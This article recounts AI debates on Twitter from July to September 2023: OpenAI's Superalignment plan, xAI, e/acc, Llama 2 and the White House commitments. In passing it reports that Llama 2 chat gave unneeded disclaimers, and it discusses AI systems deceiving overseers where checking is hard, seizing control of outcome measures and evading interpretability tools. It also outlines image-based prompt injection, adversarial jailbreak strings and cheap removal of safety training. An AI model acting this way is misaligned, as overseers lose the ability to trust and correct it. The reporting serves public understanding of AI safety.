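# AI Twitter from July to September 2023: Superalignment, xAI, Llama 2, the White House commitments and the rumor accounts

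## Twitter and its AI factions in the summer of 2023

AI Twitter was the loose network of researchers, company staff, critics, investors and anonymous accounts that discussed artificial intelligence on Twitter. Much of the public argument about advanced AI in the third quarter of 2023 happened there. Heads of AI companies posted their plans, critics replied within minutes, and journalists drew on both for their stories. That quarter, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a program for controlling AI systems smarter than people. Elon Musk founded a competitor, xAI, and Meta released a powerful model for anyone to download. Seven companies made safety pledges to the White House. Throughout the quarter, pseudonymous accounts spread leaks and guesses about secret models.

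Most of the disputes depended on a few terms. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), a guide to the rival camps, points out that people disagree about what "intend" covers, since someone's stated wishes, interests and values can differ. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual work, though people set the threshold differently. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Weights that a company publishes for download are called "open weights", and the company cannot take them back.

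### What the spring had brought

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it). Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including Musk's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign it and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). On 30 May he signed a much shorter statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority",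 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories, among them Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement contained no specific demands, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. But they had now said publicly that their industry might cause human extinction while they continued to build AI, and much of that summer's argument was about whether they meant it.

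### The groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had written about the danger for two decades, was the best known of those worried about extinction. He believed that if anyone built a superintelligence with present methods, it would kill everyone, because nobody knew how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival. In a March essay for TIME, he said that a six-month pause was not enough. Connor Leahy, who ran the London alignment company Conjecture, shared this fear and called for governments to cap the computing power used to train any model.

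Researchers on present harms thought extinction was the wrong thing to worry about. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audited the datasets behind large models, wanted attention on existing problems such as biased decisions, racist and sexist training data, and badly paid workers. Bristow and colleagues collected each camp's complaints about the other. Critics of the extinction camp said that it assigned probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, drew its members from a narrow social group, and helped companies by making their products sound powerful and steering regulators toward hypothetical machines. The extinction camp replied that its critics mocked more than they argued, and that fixing bias while ignoring loss of control was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

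Bristow and colleagues trace much of this to one factual disagreement about how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. That seems right, since talk of extinction wastes attention if the chance is negligible, but dismissing the risk is reckless if the chance is even a few percent. Twitter was a poor place to settle the question, so people argued about motives instead. Bristow and colleagues also warn against taking the division into two camps too literally. Both camps distrusted the companies and supported many of the same regulations.

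Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the extinction camp for different reasons. He thought current systems were nowhere near human-level intelligence, and that a few companies controlling AI behind closed doors would be worse than open weights. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, shared some of this doubt but was less certain. In *Existential Risk?* he said he was seeking out people who believed in the danger, and he invited readers to reply with arguments on Twitter.

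Technical details could affect the argument over open weights. In July researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions to a model inside an image. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that the method worked only on models with public weights, because the attacker has to compute how each change to the image would shift the model's output. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the post in *AI #22*, the late-July issue of his weekly newsletter, and suggested that this was a strong argument for never publishing weights. An advocate of openness could answer that public weights also let outsiders find such flaws.

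Company staff posted in their own names, and because the laboratories published little about how their models worked, an employee's reply often served as the official position. Users had complained for some time that GPT-4 was getting worse when Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, answered, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." Days later the computer scientist Matei Zaharia posted results from a paper he had written with two colleagues, which reported that GPT-4's success rate at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, announced the beginning of their end. Narayanan then found that the test contained only primes. Neither version of the model was properly checking for factors, so a change in its habitual answer looked like a collapse in ability. He did confirm that the newer version had one real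 fault, a tendency to answer before working through the steps. His analysis was sounder than the original claim, but *AI #22* also quotes people who had already accepted that claim.

Some anonymous accounts had visible ties to a laboratory. When William Fedus of OpenAI announced that the next model would stop reminding users it was a language model, he credited the change to Roon, a pseudonymous poster, which gave readers reason to treat Roon as an insider. Jimmy Apples, an account that hinted at unreleased models, had no such public endorsement. Readers had to judge accounts like this by their track records, which the posters could easily improve by deleting wrong predictions.

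### Effective accelerationism

Beff Jezos was the most visible pseudonymous account promoting a doctrine. In May 2022 it introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which met a mixed reception, according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and had put much of its money and talent into AI safety. E/acc adherents wanted AI developed as fast as possible, and they gathered in each other's replies and in Spaces, Twitter's live audio conversations. Studio Dirt reported that the account had about 67,100 followers when Forbes identified its owner as the physicist Guillaume Verdon in December 2023.

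Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter under a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They infer that futures in which matter captures more usable energy are much more probable than others. In their account, life is one result of this tendency, and intelligence is another that works faster. They describe firms and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence, because markets move resources toward whichever of them prove useful.

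The authors base their case against regulation partly on a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that rules imposed from above reduce variety and so slow adaptation. They also argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and will get it wrong even with full information. In their view, people should therefore let markets find the uses of a new technology and help the process along, following what they call the "will of the universe". They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, meaning that minds need not stay in human bodies.

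The main objection is that none of this shows the outcome to be good. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the argument an example of the naturalistic fallacy, which infers what people ought to want from what nature does. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. According to the forum contributor, adherents tended to answer that fighting the universe is pointless. That reply doesn't address whether the outcome is good, and if nobody can avoid the outcome, it is hard to see why the process needs a movement to speed it up. The appeal to Fisher has a similar gap, because fitness in his theorem means success at leaving descendants, and a population can become very good at that without anyone in it being better off.

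In a July 2023 exchange reproduced in *AI #22*, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam pressed the point about redundancy, complaining that e/acc seemed to ask people only "to be fine with the things that are happening". The researcher known as Davidad replied that it asks for active work to make the process go faster. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, objected that when history has led to good outcomes, it was because people worked to bring them about.

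A harsher charge was that e/acc accepts human extinction. A defender, commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* at the forum LessWrong, called this a smear. Jezos had said that a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less, and the defender argued that e/acc's real difference was its trust in markets to keep AI aligned. Some people in AI did hold the extreme view. Andrew Critch, a researcher who had discussed extinction with hundreds of AI professionals since 2015, recalled that more than 5% had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% that it would be good. His figures are recollections of conversations across the AI field, so they are weak evidence about e/acc. Roon, who was friendly to fast progress, rejected the cosmic argument and wrote that the only thing to accelerate toward was human flourishing.

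Many people seem to have used the label to mean a general liking for technology and a dislike of regulation, a much milder position than that of the *Notes*. Altman predicted that July that e/acc would "drop some of the stupid stuff" and take over effective altruism's old interest in human welfare. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, called both movements a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

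### A changing platform

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and his changes affected who could read these arguments, earn money from them and study them. Researchers were hurt first, before the quarter began. Twitter had long let academics collect posts free through its API, the interface programs use to request data. Stokel-Walker (2023) reported the new price on 14 March in *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*, and noted that more than 17,500 academic papers since 2020 had used Twitter data. In late May, 9to5Mac (2023) relayed a report that researchers who would not pay had until the end of the month to delete the data they had already collected. For $100 a month, a cheaper tier provided 10,000 tweets, which Nieman Lab put at 0.3% of what a researcher could previously collect free in a day.

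By Friday 30 June Twitter was requiring an account to view tweets. On Saturday 1 July Musk limited how many posts people could read in a day. Dawn's *Twitter applies temporary limit to address data scraping* gives the first limits as 6,000 for paying "verified" accounts, 600 for others and 300 for new ones. Within hours he raised them to 10,000, 1,000 and 500, according to DW's *Elon Musk applies temporary limits on reading Twitter posts* (2023). He blamed "extreme levels" of data scraping, the automated copying of posts, and said that hundreds of organizations were doing it. Musk had already complained about AI companies, and later that month he announced his own, xAI.

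Under the limits, free users who followed long threads on AI Twitter could run out of posts partway through the day, and anyone without an account who clicked a newsletter's link to a tweet reached a login page. Musk called the measures temporary but gave no end date, and they lasted in some form for at least six months. Stanusch and Rogers gathered posts with a new account in January 2024 and still met a daily limit of roughly 400 to 600, although it worked erratically (*How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, 2026).

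On 13 July Twitter began sharing advertising revenue with people who posted on the site, "starting in the replies to their posts", according to the announcement quoted in afaqs!'s *Twitter starts sharing ad revenue with creators*. To qualify, an account needed a paid subscription and at least five million views of its posts in each of the previous three months. BGR's *Twitter Finally Started Paying Creators* listed first payments ranging from $1,393 to $37,050. Because the ads appeared among the replies, a post could now earn more by starting an argument than by settling one. This gave large accounts a reason to overstate AI news, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did so more than before.

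The renaming changed the discussion least. X.com began redirecting to Twitter on 23 July, and an X replaced the bird logo the next day, according to Kim's *Twitter replaces its bird logo with an X* (2023). At the end of the month the company, by now X Corp, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had documented hate speech on the platform. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* discusses a survey in which researchers said they feared being sued too.

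### What is left of the argument

Several teams counted AI tweets around this time, but their samples end before July or start after September. For *ChatGPT in the public eye* (2024), Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues collected 368,359 English tweets from 13 February to 4 June 2023 and analyzed 178,416 of them. About 42% fell under two critical headings, "Concerns" and "Ethics". That share depends heavily on the search, which kept only tweets containing words from a list that included "fake", "wrong" and "dangerous" as well as "great" and "impressed". The sample also covers people talking about ChatGPT in general, and the factions of AI Twitter were a small part of that group.

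In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) mapped a network of 1,323 accounts discussing ChatGPT and language models from 15 March to 12 April 2023, two weeks either side of the day the pause letter reached the main news media. Use of the words "risk", "danger" and "harm" jumped on 28 March and fell back to its earlier level the next day, although the letter dominated the news for weeks. Retweets of a few influential accounts made up much of the jump, and average sentiment hardly changed. Jess and Bayhan say that the closing of academic access limited their data to a single month. Stanusch and Rogers, working without the API, scraped about 1,700 posts from November 2023 to January 2024, of which about 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI.

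Nobody knows how large the factions were in the summer of 2023. Bristow and colleagues knew of no comprehensive map of them. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread thought e/acc was a fairly small group with influence on Twitter, and there is little better evidence than that guess. Follower counts don't show a faction's size, because followers include opponents and people who came for the jokes.

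The record of what individuals said consists of surviving posts, screenshots and archived copies of some deleted ones, and newsletters that quoted tweets at the time. Mowshowitz's newsletter is the fullest of these. He often reproduced whole exchanges, including replies, and his quotations may be all that is left of some deleted posts. But he was also a participant who thought AI might well kill everyone. In the table of contents of *AI #22*, he follows his regular heading "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" with "For good reason", and calls those who would welcome it "actual monsters". His quotations are good evidence that someone posted the words, but weak evidence of what was typical. Scholarly studies are less useful for establishing what individuals said. Stanusch and Rogers paraphrased posts and removed names to protect the people who wrote them, and Bristow and colleagues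 withheld some of their references because the subject was sensitive.

Tone is the hardest thing to recover from these posts. In July Yudkowsky posted that there are no general optical illusions, and that tricking a human visual cortex would require a map of that particular cortex. He was mocking the idea that human minds are safe from the kind of attack that works on AI models. One reader replied, apparently in earnest, that he knew of many illusions that fooled everyone.

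## Superalignment and xAI: two plans for safe superintelligence, 5 to 14 July

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. A week later Elon Musk launched xAI and said it would make superintelligence safe by making it curious. Both companies thought superintelligence might arrive before 2030 and could be very dangerous. Many of their critics on Twitter agreed but argued that the plans would not work.

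### OpenAI's plan and its promise

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They began with a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods behind ChatGPT. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Leike and Sutskever expected it to fail for systems much smarter than the raters, and wrote that OpenAI had no solution.

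They proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and let it do much of the remaining work. The steps were:

1. Train the system on work that people can't easily judge. Other AI models help with the evaluation, for example by pointing out flaws that a human rater would miss. OpenAI called this scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
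2. Examine the result. Automated tools search for situations in which the model behaves badly, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the methods themselves, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the tools catch them.
4. Scale up. With vast amounts of computing power, the automated researcher helps to align more capable systems, one generation after another.

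To succeed, according to a footnote, the team would have to produce evidence that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers. Later that month, in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

OpenAI's promise of computing resources drew much of the attention. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing capacity, mostly on specialized chips, and "to date" fixed the amount as of July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by 2027, its promise would cover 20 units, not 200. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the difference in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but still thought the amount was far larger than anyone had expected. Some OpenAI staff described the promise less carefully. Nat McAleese, for example, posted about "20%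 of all of OpenAI's compute", which readers could easily take to include compute secured later.

### The argument in the replies

Mowshowitz's article reproduces much of the discussion. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who often interviewed AI safety researchers, thought people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree that the announcement was good. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who often posted about extinction, said no competitor was doing as much. He credited OpenAI with exposing itself to "accusations of failing to meet the standard they set for themselves".

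Connor Leahy summarized the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar objection more gently. She argued that a machine that can do alignment research is more or less an AGI, and asked why OpenAI would not work directly on oversight and testing. Emmett Shear joked that OpenAI's solution to the danger of more capable AI was to build it faster, though he added that the approach was not bad. The press was already confusing aligning a superintelligence with building one. Fortune (2023) wrote on 18 July that OpenAI was forming a team to create a superintelligent AI of its own.

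Leike answered that making a human-level system aligned enough to help is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was only human-level. Leike addressed this in a long comment under Mowshowitz's article, writing that language models had moved fairly slowly through the range of human ability and that GPT-4 was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research if they were aligned enough. He also said that his team would not teach AI to do research, but that others would do so anyway and the team had to have alignment methods ready when they did. This is a better defense of the team than of OpenAI, which was one of the companies doing so.

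Mowshowitz also objected that if people align one AI, which aligns a second, which aligns a third, mistakes build up as in a game of telephone. Leike compared his plan to writing the first compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Programmers can write a minimal one by hand and use it to build a better one. Similarly, he said, an AI might suggest an improved training method, and people would then apply it themselves to the next model, so flaws in the first AI need not pass to the second.

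That reply depends on people recognizing a good method when an AI proposes one. Leike thought they could, because checking work is usually easier than doing it, and he gave academic peer review as one example. Mowshowitz pointed out that, by the figure Leike quoted, reviewers agreed on whether to accept a paper only 77% of the time. When two reviewers disagree, one must be wrong, so more than a tenth of the verdicts were mistaken. He added that an AI could best deceive its overseers where checking is hard, so it helps little if checking is easy on average. This was probably the most important disagreement in the exchange, because every later step of the plan relies on people or trusted models judging research correctly.

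Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, described a related choice about how to oversee an AI. Overseers can judge its proposals before it carries them out, but then they will reject good ideas whose consequences only the AI understands. Or they can judge by results, which gives a capable AI a reason to seize control of whatever measures them. Christiano thought that neither problem was severe yet and that a lab could mix the two methods and adjust as evidence came in. Mowshowitz found this alarming because he expected the methods to stop working abruptly once a system was capable enough.

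Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike said the team would measure progress on each part of the research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. Mowshowitz objected that success with GPT-5 might reveal nothing about a superintelligence. Leike agreed that it would not be conclusive, but said his methods had to start working on some system short of the full automated researcher, and GPT-5 was a good one to check.

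They also disagreed about searching models' internals for problems. Mowshowitz argued that if developers keep whichever model looks cleanest to their tools, they may end up selecting models whose problems those tools can't detect. Leike replied that the danger depends on how often they select. A team that submits one model a week and learns only whether it passed leaks at most one bit of information about its tools each week. This limits the damage, but developers must then check less often than they would like.

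Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong, doubted that the effort was a sacrifice. He expected the team to do commercially useful work, because companies need controllable models to sell them. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, thought the commitment was a strong signal as long as the team really worked on superintelligence. Leike told them that scalable oversight would be useful immediately, but most of the work, such as interpretability and generalization, probably would not be. Habryka was glad of the intention but, given OpenAI's culture, didn't trust the company to honor it.

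The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted OpenAI to make a binding commitment to abandon work on more capable AI if the team did not succeed within four years. Without one, he said, the safety talk was "just vacuous PR". Shapira agreed that this was the obvious next step. Mowshowitz would have welcomed such a commitment, but worried it would give OpenAI a stronger reason to persuade itself that the team had succeeded. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it hoped the findings would help people "plan appropriately" if confidence stayed low.

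Yann LeCun rejected the idea of solving alignment by a deadline. He wrote that engineers never "solve" the safety of cars or turbojets but refine them continuously. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, agreed that there was no single problem to solve once. But she feared that AI might progress too fast for step-by-step refinement, in which case LeCun's turbojet comparison would not hold.

### What happened to Superalignment

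The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024, and the company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

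OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources may have had grievances. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The announcement's vague wording would have allowed OpenAI to save most of the compute for the fourth year, but that doesn't excuse the company, because it closed the team in the first year.

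Most of Kahn's sources said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The team did publish research that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasize testing the models then in development. That was a retreat from the announcement's premise that methods for current models would not be enough.

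OpenAI kept the goal of building an automated AI researcher after the Superalignment team ended. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company aimed to create one by March 2028. The goal covers research that makes AI more capable as well as alignment research, so it is closer to what Leahy and Belrose feared than to what Leike described. Superalignment's four-year deadline falls in July 2027, and OpenAI has not announced a solution.

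### Musk's curious machine

Musk, who had signed the March letter asking for a pause, announced xAI on 12 July. Its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Its 12 early staff, including Musk, were all men, and most had worked at Google or DeepMind (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was an adviser.

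That evening Musk joined two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, in a Twitter Space. He told them he would still pause work on superintelligence if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic. He said he would therefore try to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*.

He explained what he meant in a second Space with the xAI team on 14 July. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and would seek the truth. Fortune (2023) quotes his reason: "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He argued that Mars is less interesting than Earth with people on it, so an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to keep people around. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, partly because someone would have to choose whose morality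 to use. He also feared that a small change could turn a moral goal into its opposite, a problem known as the Waluigi effect after the evil double of a Nintendo character. According to a machine transcript at Readwise, he argued that nobody can invert physics in this way.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, replied three days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the idea but thought that a maximally curious AI would be bad for people and that nobody knew how to build one. He wrote that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might learn what it wanted from a few thousand dissections and then switch to simulations, or lose interest in people. Musk had compared people with bare planets, but Alexander argued that a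 superintelligence could compare them with anything it could build from the same atoms.

Alexander's other objection was that training rewards behavior that looks curious, which many different goals can produce. This problem applies to every company. An AI might explore jungles and send probes to Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could reach that goal most easily by emptying the solar system. Or it might value complexity, and random noise is by some measures more complex than people. He thought developers should first build AI that follows orders. An owner can order an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop, but a curious AI has no reason to listen. He also doubted the Waluigi effect, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler and it had not started doing so. If the effect were real, an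 AI trained to be curious could also turn into the opposite.

In *AI #22*, Mowshowitz tried to repair the argument by suggesting that an AI could perhaps be curious about humans in particular, as some people are fascinated by trains and little else. He also granted that xAI could make this trait permanent and that no rival AI would outcompete the curious one. This version deals with Alexander's worry that the AI would get bored and move on, but it leaves open how the AI would treat people. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would want to be something that scientists find interesting but don't otherwise value. At most, Musk's argument gives an AI a reason to keep some humans in existence, but not to let them live as they want.

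### Musk's predictions and xAI's later course

In the first Space, Musk said he would be surprised if superintelligence did not exist in "roughly the five- or six-year timeframe", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says 'digital superintelligence' could exist in 5–6 years*. He defined it as an AI smarter than any human at anything. Two days later he predicted that AGI, usually considered a lower bar, would arrive in 2029, give or take a year. He also expected a shortage of voltage transformers within about a year and of electricity within two. *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, a forum post summarizing the event, gives the same dates. The shortage predictions are hard to score because he didn't say what would count as a shortage.

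His predicted date for AGI can't be judged yet, but he also proposed a test. He said nothing should be called AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, and asked, "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution?" He called this only one threshold for AGI, and by late July 2023 he had narrowed the test to questions in physics. Mowshowitz argued at the time that it was a poor test because a system might solve such a problem without being generally intelligent.

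Two xAI founders who spoke in the July 2023 Space later left the company. Kyle Kosic, who had said there that monopoly was the biggest danger of AI, went back to OpenAI in 2024, and Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025. xAI absorbed Twitter in March 2025 and merged with Musk's SpaceX early in 2026. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Musk had suggested in the 2023 Space that any verified human might vote on xAI's future, perhaps for a $10 fee, but the mergers seem to have gone ahead without such a vote.

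The promise of truth-seeking is easier to compare with the record of Grok, the chatbot that xAI introduced in November 2023. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Grok posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, days before the company launched Grok 4. Users then found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering contentious questions, and xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the model's instructions. In the 2023 Space Musk had complained that language models repeat what is popular instead of what is true, and by that standard repeating the owner's views is no better. These episodes show that xAI had trouble controlling what its model aimed at, as Alexander had predicted for any company, though they don't measure how often Grok gets ordinary facts right.

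In March 2026 Musk also said that Grok had many problems and needed to be rebuilt from the foundations, according to PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that in November the company laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok's image and video generator. By then they were part of a group called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

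## Llama 2 and the White House commitments, 18 July to 12 September

On 18 July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models, for anyone to download. The release started a more immediate argument on AI Twitter, which was still arguing about how OpenAI and xAI would control superintelligence. Three days later, Meta and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for dangers and guard unreleased weights from theft.

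### What Meta released

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each size had a base version, which continues a text, and a chat version, which Meta had trained to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that they trained the models on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of publicly available text. They delayed releasing a fourth model, with 34 billion weights, because they had not had time to test it enough for dangerous behavior. Outsiders could run and alter Llama 2 but could not rebuild it, because Meta did not publish the training data.

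According to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), Llama 2 beat most other open models except at coding, but performed worse than GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

Meta had released the first Llama in February for research only, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2's license allowed commercial use, with conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission. Nobody could use Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model, and a separate policy banned uses such as fraud and weapons work.

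LeCun announced on Twitter that Llama 2 was "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of that term, objected within days because Llama 2's license restricted who could use the model and for what, which the definition doesn't allow. The restrictions made little difference to most startups and university labs. The label was useful to Meta because programmers tend to trust open-source software and European lawmakers were considering lighter rules for open-source AI.

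### The argument over open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on the day of the release that openness makes software safer because more people can find and fix its problems. LeCun expected Llama 2 to change the market, since small companies could now build products without paying OpenAI or Google for access. He also made a political argument on Twitter throughout the year, that people would eventually get most of their information through AI assistants and that a few companies on the American west coast should not control them all.

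Mowshowitz worried in *AI #22* that, because a release is permanent, people might make a published model dangerous years later with methods nobody had thought of when it came out. He called Llama 2 "bad precedent" but did not think the model itself was very dangerous, and said he would worry more about open models roughly halfway between GPT-4 and a future GPT-5. LeCun answered that existing models were too weak to threaten anyone's survival, so there was no reason to restrict them yet. Both could be right about Llama 2, but they disagreed about whether a company that had built its reputation on openness would stop releasing its models before they became dangerous.

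The other objection was that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Llama 2's chat version had strong ones, and Mowshowitz found it even more prone to unnecessary disclaimers than ChatGPT. In October the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish and three colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of the 13-billion-weight chat model for less than $200, and that it kept its general abilities. Defenders of open weights could reply that a criminal would learn little from Llama 2 that a web search wouldn't provide. That was a fair answer in 2023, but it gets weaker as models improve.

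An attack published on 27 July gave both sides some support. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues found a way to compute strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots ignore their safety training. They worked out the strings on open models, including one built on the first Llama, and found that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Unlike the image attack Narayanan had discussed, this one did not require the weights of the model under attack. Open weights had let academics discover a flaw in closed products, as Zuckerberg would have predicted, but they could help attackers in the same way.

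### The eight pledges

On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to:

1. Have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and each other, and join a forum that develops common safety standards.
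3. Protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
7. Prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

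The first pledge required testers to pay particular attention to five dangers. They would check whether a model made it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it could find and exploit security flaws. They would also examine what it could do with tools, including controlling physical systems, whether it could copy itself, and whether it caused societal harms such as discrimination. Mowshowitz was pleased to see self-copying on a government list, but would have added self-improvement, planning and manipulation.

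The White House wrote in its fact sheet that users would know "when content is AI generated", but the pledge itself covers only sound and images, so ChatGPT's text was exempt. Text is much harder to identify, and OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI writing the week of the announcement because it was too inaccurate.

A clause at the top of the agreement limited any pledge that mentioned particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. The limit applied to the pledges on red-teaming, weight security, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarks and public reports, so on the day the companies signed, those five pledges covered no model that anyone could use. The word "current" was also ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, ordinary progress would bring most serious models into scope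 within a few years. If the frontier moved with each new release, a company could keep its models just behind the leader's, and the five pledges would never apply to them.

The fact sheet stated that the companies agreed that weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta had published Llama 2's weights that same week. Mowshowitz hoped the sentence would lay the groundwork for telling Meta to stop releasing weights, but it required very little. Meta had released Llama 2 on purpose, and could point to the delayed fourth model as evidence that it had considered the risks. Llama 2 was also below the frontier, and the detailed pledge protects only unreleased weights. That pledge might have prevented a leak like the one in March, but it gave nobody grounds to object to Llama 2 or its successors.

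### What the pledges were worth

Mowshowitz called the agreement "excellent news". He reasoned that each company probably wanted to take precautions but feared falling behind rivals, and that a joint promise reduced this fear. He liked six of the eight pledges. He was uneasy about the seventh's emphasis on bias, because the agreement did not mention extinction, and he dismissed the eighth as empty talk.

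Ladish agreed that it was a great start, but he wanted the companies to say in advance what they would do if testers found a capability that threatened human survival. The lack of such a commitment was a serious gap, since a company could find such a danger, report it and still release the model without breaking its word.

The economist Robin Hanson speculated that the agreement would make further action less likely, because politicians had felt they must do something and now they had. Mowshowitz answered that the White House was already drafting an executive order and wanted legislation. He was right about the next few months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in 2026 the White House was collecting voluntary promises again. Hanson's prediction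 looks better after three years, although the change of president explains the reversal more simply than his theory does.

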